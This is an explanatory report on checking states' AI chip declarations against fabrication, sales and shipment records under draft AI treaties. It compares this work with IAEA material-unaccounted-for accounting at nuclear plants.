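# Checking AI chip declarations against fabrication and shipment records

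## Chips, the records they leave and what a declaration claims

AI chips are processors built for machine learning arithmetic. Companies install thousands of them in data centres to train and run AI systems. In recent years researchers have drafted international agreements to restrict or monitor the most dangerous AI development. Most of the drafts rely on chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can find and count. Under such an agreement, each state would begin by making a chip declaration, a formal statement of the types, quantities and locations of its AI chips and, where available, their serial numbers.

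An inspecting body would then have to check the list. Counting the listed chips is easier than finding out whether the state left some off, which requires evidence from outside the declaration. The obvious source is the records of each chip's manufacture, sale and, in most cases, shipment across a border. Inspectors can add up those records to get the number of chips the state ought to have. If the declaration lists fewer, somebody has to explain the difference.

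Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so several small data centres may replace a large one. Covert data centres are hard to find in any case, while the chips come through a narrow supply chain. Scher and Thiergart propose locating the chips at one moment, either by self-report and physical inspection or by monitoring fabrication plants, and keeping them under watch from then on. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, likewise expect most existing computing capacity to come under monitoring through declarations made when a state joins an agreement, so the monitoring would depend heavily on those first declarations.

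### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares 1,000 chips at one data centre. Inspectors count 1,000 there, and the types and serial numbers match the declaration, so it is correct. If the state has another 200 chips in a building across town that it never mentioned, the declaration is still correct but incomplete, and the inspectors could repeat their count every month without learning anything about the 200. A declaration can also be complete but incorrect, for example if the state lists all 1,200 chips but gives the wrong address for 50 of them.

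The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. IAEA training slides associate correctness with assurance that nobody has diverted declared material, and completeness with assurance that no undeclared material exists. According to its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA focused primarily on material at declared sites until the 1990s, when undeclared material and activities came to light in some states that had already accepted full inspection. In 1993 it began a programme to improve its ability to verify completeness as well. It still promises only "credible" assurance and acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

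The glossary also defines undeclared material as material that a state has not declared *but has a duty to declare*. The same qualification applies to chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, analyze only AI accelerators, not consumer graphics cards. If a treaty also covered only AI accelerators, a warehouse full of gaming cards left out of a declaration would not count as undeclared, whatever its owner could do with them.

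### The balance in words

Nuclear inspectors use a material balance to look for discrepancies. They take the opening stock, add everything that came in, subtract everything that went out, and compare the result with the stock they find on site. For a state's chips, the additions are domestic production and imports, and the removals are exports and destruction.

A state that starts the year with 1,000 chips, imports 300, exports 60 and scraps 40 should have 1,200 at the end of the year, according to its records. If inspectors can find only 1,000, the other 200 are "unaccounted-for chips", meaning that production and trade records imply they exist but no verified inventory contains them. Inspectors can't tell the cause from the shortfall alone. A clerk may have entered a shipment twice, a crate may still be in transit, or somebody may have hidden the chips.

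How serious a gap of 200 is depends on what is being measured. For countable items at a nuclear plant, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects no gap, and any gap points to a problem that needs investigating. Some gap is normal for loose material, such as powder or liquid, because every measurement carries error. A finished chip is a countable item, but many of the records behind it are in wafers, dollars or market shares. Converting those figures into chips can also introduce error, so an inspector who relies on them should expect some gap, much as with loose material.

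A balance also needs a verified opening stock, which nobody has when a state submits its first declaration. One solution is to start from a date when the stock was negligible and add up everything since. Growth makes this easier because recent shipments account for most of the computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing power even if no chip ever wore out. Older and weaker chips make up a larger share of the number of chips than of computing power.

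### One chip from wafer to scrap

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading US designers of AI chips, outsource manufacturing. Some also share the design work. Epoch AI lists Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner, and Marvell and Alchip among Amazon's. So more than one company may have records of the same chip even before production starts.

Production starts at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. For nearly all leading AI chips, the foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres, the process generations used to make current AI chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. The main exception is Huawei, which also has chips made in China.

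TSMC prints many copies of a circuit on each silicon wafer and measures its output in wafers. A total wafer count is poor evidence about AI chips because most wafers are used for other products. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the four US designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking gear. An inspector would need the foundry's orders broken down by customer and design.

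Next the wafer is cut into individual chips, called dies. The foundry or a specialist test house tests the dies electrically, and the share that works is the yield. Test records therefore show the number of usable dies, which the wafer count alone does not. Without them, an inspector has to estimate that number from the wafer count and an assumed yield, so the estimate depends on the assumption.

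A working die still needs memory. TSMC uses a process called CoWoS to mount the logic die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin silicon layer that wires them together. The three HBM makers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. CoWoS packaging and HBM are much better evidence than wafers because almost all of both goes into AI products, according to Epoch AI. The same account puts the four designers' share of CoWoS supply at roughly 80–85% after TSMC expanded its capacity during 2025, but elsewhere Epoch AI puts it at over 90% for the year. The estimates may differ because they cover different periods or use different methods. The difference matters because an undeclared buyer would be in the remaining share, which is about twice as large under the lower estimate.

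Memory sales are hard to convert into a count of AI chips. Epoch AI tracks memory in dollars, and the amount per chip varies. Nvidia's H200 carries 141 gigabytes and its B300 carries 288, so the memory for one B300 would equip two H200s. Memory can also ship before the chips that will use it are made. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls effectively closed that market. A memory maker's sales ledger would record the shipment, but an inspector could not learn from it how many AI chips those stacks ended up in, or when.

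Most people use "AI chip" to mean the packaged part, but the unit of counting still needs to be defined in advance. Nvidia's Blackwell package holds two large dies, so a count of dies would be twice a count of packages.

Manufacturers then mount the package on a board and build the boards into servers. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, and they count boards, servers and racks. Servers commonly hold eight chips, but some hold a different number, so converting a server count into a chip count requires knowing the configuration. Serial numbers become useful to an inspector around this stage. Nvidia's data-centre boards each carry one, which the company's management software can read, so someone at a rack can tell the boards apart.

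The inspector lacks a shared list that would link the serial number to a factory record, a buyer and a present address. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Makers would register every high-performance chip at manufacture, and a central database would hold its serial number, its owners, its declared use and each transfer between organisations or across borders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens such a registry to nuclear accountancy and rates it feasible in the near term. With one in place, inspectors could work out the balance by counting items, but chips sold before the registry existed would still need tracing by other means.

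The public record of chip sales is in dollars. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI observes that the company does not consistently break its sales down by chip, so outsiders have to estimate the mix and the prices. The best public data are therefore estimates for batches of chips, which Epoch AI sorts by designer, chip type and period, and they do not list individual chips. The vendor's own invoices are more detailed, and an inspecting body would want them.

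Shipping adds freight papers and customs entries, in which traders give a value, a quantity or weight, and a broad product code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that analysts use heading 8542 to trace semiconductor flows and spot suspicious intermediaries. But that heading covers all integrated circuits, and a chip already inside a server normally travels under a different heading.

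At the data centre, an inspector can finally compare the operator's asset register with the hardware. Two mismatches are likely even when everyone is honest. First, delivered chips may still be waiting for installation, and Epoch AI aims to count chips at delivery, whether or not they are running. Second, the owner may not be the user. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they train on. A treaty has to specify whether a state "holds" the chips on its soil, those its companies own, or those its companies rent abroad. Otherwise two states could both declare the same chips, or neither might declare them.

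Records are weakest at the end of a chip's life. Used chips pass through brokers and secondhand dealers, and eventually to recyclers. No small group of firms controls this trade, and there is no common form of record. Epoch AI does not explicitly subtract retired chips from its totals, reasoning that the effect is probably small while deployments grow so fast. That seems reasonable for a world total. But if a single state is missing 200 chips, its most convenient explanation is that it scrapped them, which is very hard to disprove without a destruction record that lists serial numbers.

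### Counting chips and counting capacity

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. ("Dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros.) Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so one million of them count as about 2.3 million.

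Chip count and computing capacity can quickly diverge. A state that retires 2,300 H100s and installs 1,000 TPUv7s has 1,300 fewer chips but the same capacity. A state that declares the right number of chips but describes its TPUv7s as H100s has understated its capacity by more than half, and an inspector who only counted chips would miss it. The capacity measure is also inexact, because it rests on paper specifications and real performance also depends on other factors, such as memory and networking.

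Published totals need care for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July, use a figure of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless, because the first measures capacity, the second counts chips, and their dates differ. Reconciliation is best done with a separate balance for each chip type, kept in whole chips and converted only at the end to estimate how much computing power the gap could represent.

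### Whether any state has to declare its chips

As of July 2026, the duty to declare existed only in proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them that month and described no agreement in force. In its 2025 brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise described an international system for reporting on the development of highly capable models as an idea that computer scientists were discussing.

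Existing legal duties fall mainly on companies. A US rule of 13 January 2026 allowed case-by-case licences for exporting chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), exporters must make a series of certifications, which include identifying their customers' remote end users in certain countries of concern. The US government therefore learns something about the chips China imports without the Chinese government declaring anything.

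The United Arab Emirates is closer to being accountable for its chips as a state. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a US commitment to continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance". A supplier could require regular stock reports as part of such a condition. However, security compliance differs from a declaration, and the arrangement is bilateral, with no international inspectorate.

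The United States and China had not taken up the subject in their diplomacy by the summer. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported in May that the two countries would open formal talks, but MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) found chip export controls "notably absent" from the summit that produced those talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practice and exclude export controls and anything resembling an arms-control treaty.

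## What draft AI agreements ask states to declare

No state has a duty to declare its chips, but researchers have drafted clauses that would create one. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans AI training above a certain scale, possibly for decades. A Coalition Technical Body would keep track of the chips. Article V covers existing chips and Article VI covers new ones.

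### Which chips a state would have to list

Article V requires a state to declare a set of chips only if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected by a fast network or work together on the same job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each have exactly 16, so the state would not have to declare them, but with a third server in the same building it would have to declare all 24 chips. The memory limit also covers some smaller sets. Ten H200s calculate no faster than ten H100s, but together they have 1,410 gigabytes of memory, so the state would have to declare them.

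The draft also defines an H100-equivalent differently from Epoch AI, using the speed of 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit. A chip that runs no faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit numbers therefore counts for twice as much under the draft. Inspectors who compared declarations in one unit with estimates in the other could find a discrepancy where none exists, which is another reason to reconcile in whole chips.

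Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly by working out how long a violator's training runs would take. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about a week to complete a run of 10²² operations, the size at which the draft requires monitoring, and two years to complete one of 10²⁴, the size it bans. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few people would own that many by accident. The limit would still be hard to enforce. The drafters estimate that finding 10,000 chips at one site is probably easy, finding 1,000 is uncertain, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

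### The clauses as entries in a balance

An inspector could fill in most of a material balance from the draft's clauses:

| Entry in the balance | What the draft provides |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | A register within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, with location, type, quantity, network links and, where available, serial numbers (Article V) |
| Check on the opening stock | Sales records from vendors and server makers "covering the previous few years" (Appendix D) |
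| Domestic production | Monitoring of memory and logic chip factories, testing, packaging and assembly (Article VI) |
| Imports and exports | At least 14 days' notice of every transfer, which the Technical Body must approve and inspectors may watch (Article V) |
| Destruction | A certificate for each destruction under supervision (Article V) |
| Closing stock | A new register at least every 90 days, plus inspections on site (Article V) |

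Once all this was in place, inspectors would have nearly complete records. The rule on destruction is particularly useful because broken chips count as working ones until the Technical Body has certified their destruction. A state that was 200 chips short could not explain the gap by saying it had scrapped them, because without a certificate they would still count as working chips. If inspectors can't track a factory's output, Article VI also requires it to stop making AI chips until they can.

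The count of existing chips is the weak part of the declaration, because nobody was keeping this inventory when vendors sold them. For these chips, Appendix D relies on the sales records of vendors such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and of server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. The state's own authorities would get the complete records, and foreign inspectors could spot-check samples. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, Appendix D rates supply chain records as more useful to foreign inspectors than to domestic authorities, even though the inspectors would see fewer of them.

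A government that wanted to hide chips could press its own companies to change their ledgers. Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Supermicro are American, while Huawei and Lenovo are Chinese. For most American designs, inspectors could compare the company's ledger with records from the foundry in Taiwan and the memory makers in South Korea. They would have no such outside check on a chip that a Chinese firm designed, made and sold within China.

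### Where the totals could mislead

Suppose vendors' records for the past three years show 60,000 chips sold into a state, which also owns 5,000 chips bought before the records begin. If the state hides 5,000 of the newer chips and registers the rest, the register will list 60,000 chips, the same total as the sales records. Comparing serial numbers would reveal the discrepancy, because 5,000 registered chips would be missing from the sales records and 5,000 sold chips would be missing from the register. But Article V requires serial numbers only "where available", and the comparison works only if vendors recorded them for each sale. Without them, inspectors would have to reconstruct the state's earlier purchases, much as nuclear inspectors had to reconstruct past production to check the first declarations of South Africa and North Korea.

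The exemption for small sets can create a gap between sales records and the register even when nobody is hiding anything. If 300 laboratories and small firms each own one server with eight H100s, the sales records will include 2,400 more chips than the register. Article V requires states only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when small sets grow into large ones. Scher and colleagues considered registering these chips too but left that out, partly because they expect few to remain unregistered once the larger sets are on the list. They don't estimate how many, and an inspector would need an estimate before deciding whether a gap of 2,400 was innocent.

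Timing could also cause a gap. Article V gives states 120 days to register everything above the limit. Under the timeline in Appendix D, however, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would need two years for the rest. For about twenty months after the Article V deadline, some of the missing chips could therefore be ones that the state's own officials had not yet found.

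Chips in states outside the agreement appear on no register. Article VI would block most new shipments to those states, but chips already sold there would remain. If some of them later reached a secret site in a member state, that state's register and its vendors' sales records could still match. Taiwan needs separate treatment because its diplomatic status complicates treaty membership and its factories make most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest as a precedent the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

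The two articles and Appendix D contain no rule for judging a discrepancy. They give an inspector who finds 2,400 chips missing no guidance on whether to accept the gap, ask for an explanation or treat it as a violation. If negotiators left this open, the United States and China would probably have to argue about the acceptable size of a gap after one had appeared, when each side would already know which answer favored it.

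### Following each chip from the factory

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a stricter kind of chip accounting. Baker uses it to show that nuclear arms control methods could work for chips, and says it is not a policy suggestion. States would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and would also report the machines that make such chips. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, stores and destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. The scheme has no exemption for sets of 16, although Baker notes that private owners of commodity chips might need separate rules.

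Inspectors would then look for each way of getting a chip to a secret site. A factory might under-report its output, so inspectors would put instruments on its machines, monitor its purchases of materials and check what leaves the gate. A data centre might ship chips elsewhere, so inspectors would pick identifiers at random from its declared list and ask to see those chips. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep chips for a minimum period, so that operators could not claim they had just sent the selected chips away. Baker also offers the alternative of storing old chips until they are obsolete, when a state would gain very little by pretending to destroy them.

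Baker also gives a formula for the number of checks. If *M* chips out of *N* are missing, the number of random checks that gives inspectors a probability *p* of picking at least one of them is:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

If 10,000 chips out of 500,000 are missing, 114 random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that is missing, so a state with twice as many chips and twice as many missing would need no more checks.

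If inspectors pick serial numbers from the state's own register, they test only its correctness, because they can never pick a chip that the state left off. To test completeness, they would have to pick from the vendors' sales records and ask the state to produce each chip. The spot checks in Appendix D could then be quite powerful, if the records include serial numbers and inspectors choose the sample themselves.

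But inspectors would again need a rule for discrepancies. Suppose owners have innocently lost track of 1% of the chips vendors sold, through resale or bad record-keeping. Even if no chips were hidden, a sample of 114 would include at least one missing chip about two times in three. Inspectors would have to follow up each missing chip or decide in advance how many to tolerate.

The scheme has a larger problem with old chips. Baker reasons that a chip at a secret site must either come from secret production or have left a declared site, and that inspectors would be watching for both. The argument is good for chips made after the accounts begin, but a chip bought years earlier and never declared fits neither case. Inspectors would have to find it by satellite, through informants or by visiting suspicious buildings at short notice. Baker includes all these methods and tentatively judges the scheme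 highly reliable. That seems too generous for the first few years, when many chips would be older than the accounts.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a global compute supply registry alongside its database of individual chips. Chipmakers, foundries and other suppliers would report their production volumes, specifications, sales and destinations to an international body. Its inspectors would compare the reports with factory output logs, customs and shipping documents, and the purchase records of large cloud companies. The registry would suit a material balance well because the production and import figures would come from someone other than the declaring state.

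The registry would need every producer to take part. The paper suggests that technical agencies, trade bodies and the governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could define which chips count and coordinate the work. China is not on that list, and without reports from Chinese factories nobody could complete a balance for China. Under the paper's plan for export controls, any difference between the declared and actual deployment of chips would also trigger penalties and further scrutiny. As the sampling example shows, such a strict rule could punish honest states quite often. Investigating discrepancies before imposing penalties would make more sense.

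These schemes all depend on tracking chips, which Scher and Thiergart argue for partly because chips are closer than buildings to the AI activity a treaty would regulate. They also conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, since a banned training run could be split across sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. This supports a low limit like the one in the MIRI draft.

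Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that chip tracking has weak points too. Counting chips by hand works only if the agreement also prevents smuggling. Chips could instead report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its reports. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, though they expect chips to be the more reliable target.

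### Where eight proposals put their effort

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposals by the problem each one addresses: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, or finding existing chips that nobody declared. The eight proposals include the MIRI draft, Scher and Thiergart's report and the registry paper.

They find that the proposals concentrate on monitored sites. Their tables contain 15 kinds of policy for those sites, 11 for new chips and 8 for hidden ones. These counts depend on how the policies are grouped, so they are only a rough measure of effort. The gaps in individual proposals are more informative. Six of the eight proposals would track chip production, but the registry paper and a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre list no policy for finding hidden capacity. The registry paper might be classified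 differently, since it predicts that its database of individual chips will help regulators detect hidden clusters. The database could do so only for chips that had been entered in it.

The tables also have no row for comparing declarations with past sales. The policies for finding hidden chips consist of physical detection, such as satellite images and power monitoring, and human sources, such as whistleblowers and interviews. Koopmanschap and Barten mention sales records elsewhere as a way to locate facilities, and they use a count of 20.2 million chips worldwide to estimate how many have no known owner. But they treat this as part of the search for buildings and do not develop it into a check on a state's declaration.

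This leaves out an advantage of reconciliation, which is that it depends less on the size of the hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, because a small site looks like any other building. But if a state hides 10,000 chips, the gap between its declaration and the records is 10,000 whether the chips are in one warehouse or a hundred offices. The records have to be good enough to show that gap, which becomes harder as the total number of hidden chips falls.

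They also argue that if states can track all new chips, they have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, because nobody could add to a secret stock afterwards. They consider such tracking technically feasible today, since few companies make the essential parts and inspectors could stop production in the worst case. If they are right, most of the uncertainty would come from the first declaration, where the records are weakest. They assess only technical feasibility, not commercial and legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

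### Commercial and state secrecy

Firms and states may not want to hand over the records. Baker expects the users of AI chips to object that inspections would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs. Even the location of a data centre can be sensitive. Baker replies that states have accepted similar or worse intrusions before. Nearly all of them have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker relies on inspection methods that would keep data and software private, but engineers would have to develop those first. Operators might still worry about having inspectors near their machines, as nuclear operators presumably did.

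The precedent is encouraging, but states made those concessions over weapons they already feared. In 2023, Baker thought they would probably accept less for AI because AI security was a fairly low priority, but that this might change as the risks became more pressing.

Reconciliation avoids part of the objection, since inspectors can count chips without knowing what they compute. But inspectors need sales ledgers, which Baker's examples don't cover. A ledger shows how many chips each customer bought and when, and competitors could use it to guess a company's plans. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement, and limiting foreign inspectors to samples would reduce the risk.

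It would also weaken the balance, because inspectors can't work out a total from a handful of sales records. As a compromise, vendors could give inspectors the total for each chip type and country, along with a list of serial numbers without names or prices. Inspectors would choose serial numbers from the list, and the vendor would show them only the matching records. Inspectors would still have to check the list against the foundry's output, in case the vendor had left some chips off.

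Military and intelligence agencies will be harder to satisfy. Article VII of the draft, which covers checks on chip use, allows for more automated monitoring and less physical access by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Article V has no such exception, so a state would have to register the location, type and quantity of its military chips like any other chips. It might agree if the register stayed confidential. Scher and colleagues cite the 1991 START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

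A state might also leave its secret programmes off the register. Appendix D argues that even these programmes will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible for chips from Nvidia or AMD, which a government can't make for itself. However, the buyer on the invoice may be a contractor or reseller, and inspectors would then need the state's permission to question that company.

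## Material unaccounted for in nuclear plants

The MIRI agreement has no rule for deciding when a gap between the records and the stock is too large, but nuclear inspectors have used one since the 1970s, with mixed results. They apply it at plants that handle uranium or plutonium in loose form, which can't be counted as separate items. These are enrichment plants, reprocessing plants (which dissolve spent reactor fuel and extract its plutonium) and plants that make fresh fuel from that plutonium. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, counted about 25 such plants in operation worldwide.

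### The equation

The operator of such a plant divides it into "material balance areas", drawn so that somebody can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays inside. At intervals, usually once a year, the operator measures the whole stock. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* writes the material balance in symbols:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB and PE are the physical inventories, the stocks that the operator measures at the beginning and end of the period. X is the sum of all increases, including any newly produced plutonium, and Y is the sum of all decreases, including measured waste. The part in brackets is called the book inventory. MUF is negative when the operator finds more material than the book inventory.

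A hypothetical plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships 950, so its book inventory is 250 kilograms. If the operator measures 240, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 10 kilograms.

The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next. If the operator overstates this year's closing stock by 2 kilograms, this year's MUF comes out 2 kilograms too low and next year's 2 kilograms too high. Adding the two years' MUF together cancels the error, and the IAEA also looks at the running total.

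A state can hide the removal of plutonium from the plant in two main ways. It can leave the loss in the accounts, where it becomes part of MUF, and hope that inspectors will attribute it to measurement error. The glossary calls this "diversion into MUF". Or it can falsify the accounts by declaring that the containers still hold the plutonium it removed. MUF then stays near zero, and inspectors can find the loss only by measuring containers themselves. They measure a random sample and compare their results with the operator's. The rest of the method deals mostly with diversion into MUF.

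### Why some errors average out

Whether 10 kilograms is a worrying MUF depends on how well the plant can measure. The yardstick is sigma MUF (σMUF), the standard deviation that MUF would have from measurement error alone. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a program that simulates nuclear accounting, derives it from a simple model of a single measurement:

measured amount = true amount × (1 + *R* + *S*)

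*R* is the random error, which takes a new value with every measurement, sometimes above zero and sometimes below. *S* is the systematic error, which stays the same over a series of measurements. For example, a scale calibrated 0.5% too high will read 0.5% too high all year.

Suppose the invented plant receives its 1,000 kilograms in 100 batches of 10 kilograms, with a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.5% (both as standard deviations). The random error on each batch is 0.1 kilograms. Some batches are measured high and others low, so these errors partly cancel. The variances of independent errors add, so the standard deviation for 100 batches is 0.1 × √100, or 1 kilogram. The systematic error on each batch is 0.05 kilograms, but it has the same sign every time, so over 100 batches it adds up to 0.05 × 100, or 5 kilograms.

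In general, for a total amount *T* measured in *n* equal batches, with relative standard deviations δR and δS:

variance of *T* = *T*² × (δR² / *n* + δS²)

Taking more measurements reduces the random error but not the systematic error. The operator can reduce systematic error only by measuring a known standard and correcting the instrument, and some unknown error will remain after the correction.

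To get from there to σMUF, Sandia adds up the variances of the receipts, the shipments and the change in stock. The stock needs an extra step. If the operator measures the opening and closing stock with the same instrument and doesn't recalibrate it in between, both figures are wrong by the same percentage and most of the error disappears when one is subtracted from the other. In the formula this appears as a negative term, −2 × PB × PE × δS². For the invented plant, with separate instruments for receipts, shipments and stock, the errors are:

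| Entry | Amount | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 1,000 kg | 1.0 kg | 5.0 kg |
| Shipments | 950 kg | 1.0 kg | 4.8 kg |
| Change in stock | from 200 to 240 kg | 0.7 kg | 0.2 kg |

Squaring all six errors, adding them and taking the square root gives a σMUF of about 7.1 kilograms. Nearly all of this comes from two instruments that are each slightly off all year, so if the operator eliminated random error, σMUF would fall only to about 6.9 kilograms.

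### How much plutonium, and how soon

Inspectors also need to know how large a loss they are trying to catch. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. This amount includes material that would be lost in processing. The time allowed for detection depends roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the detection goals come from the 2001 edition.

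| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | as for plutonium | 1 month |
| Either of these in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

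The IAEA may allow itself longer in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity.

Critics consider the quantities too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton weapon needs 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium, depending on the builder's skill. If those estimates are right, 8 kilograms is more than such a weapon needs. The rest of this section uses the official figure, which is already hard to meet.

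### The alarm level and the detectable loss

A test of MUF can raise a false alarm or fail to detect missing material. According to Kuperman and colleagues, an expert group that advises the IAEA recommended a detection probability of at least 90 to 95%, with false alarms in less than 5% of cases. The usual calculation assumes a 95% detection probability and a 5% false alarm rate.

Assume first that nothing is missing. MUF then varies around zero with a standard deviation of σMUF, and inspectors treat it as normally distributed. They want an alarm level that MUF will exceed by chance only 5% of the time. In a normal distribution that point lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle:

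alarm level = 1.645 σMUF

Now assume that an amount *L* really has gone. MUF varies around *L* instead of zero, with the same spread. For the alarm to go off 95% of the time, 95% of the possible values must lie above the alarm level, so *L* has to be a further 1.645 standard deviations higher:

detectable loss = 1.645 σMUF + 1.645 σMUF = 3.29 σMUF

A loss equal to the alarm level will trigger the alarm half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger.

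At the invented plant, the alarm level is 11.6 kilograms and the detectable loss is 23.3 kilograms. The MUF of 10 kilograms raises no alarm, even though it is larger than a significant quantity of plutonium, which is 8 kilograms. If a state had stolen 8 kilograms, the test would probably have missed it.

The 5% false-alarm probability is a choice. The 2001 glossary said that the IAEA usually set it at 5% or less, while the 2022 edition gives 1% as its example. At 1%, the alarm level rises to 2.33 σMUF and the detectable loss to 3.97 σMUF, so inspectors get fewer false alarms but can miss larger losses.

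In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) favors accepting more false alarms at nuclear plants, as people did at airports after the attacks of September 2001. Kuperman and colleagues, including Lyman, also report that operators who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them or even switch the system off. The gain would be small in any case, since doubling the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% reduces the detectable loss by only about a ninth, from 3.29 to 2.93 σMUF.

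### A plant that handles tonnes

The significant quantity is fixed, but σMUF grows with the amount of material passing through a plant. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore concluded in a 1990 paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?*, that the IAEA couldn't meet its own goal at a large plutonium plant.

Miller's example, as Lyman reports it, was the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The IAEA's standard expected uncertainty for a balance at a plant of this type was 1%. Miller put the detectable loss at:

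*E* = 3.29 × δ × *A*

Here δ is the relative uncertainty and *A* is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between two inventories. With one inventory a year, the formula gives 246 kilograms, which is more than 30 significant quantities.

Working backwards gives a yearly throughput of about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium for the plant, a σMUF of about 75 kilograms and an alarm level of about 123 kilograms. If the state took 8 kilograms over the year, the chance of an alarm would be roughly 6%, compared with 5% if it took nothing.

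A MUF of 123 kilograms would be enough to set off the alarm, and a loss of 246 kilograms would set it off 95 times in 100. Lyman confuses these two thresholds when he says that a diversion would have to exceed 246 kilograms before anyone could conclude with 95% certainty that measurement error was not the cause. The correction doesn't help the IAEA much, since 123 kilograms is still 15 significant quantities.

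To detect 8 kilograms of missing plutonium under these rules, the plant would have to measure to within about 0.03%, some thirty times better than the 1% standard. With a 1% error, it could detect that loss only if less than about 243 kilograms of plutonium passed through between inventories. Rokkasho at full capacity would process that much in 12 days.

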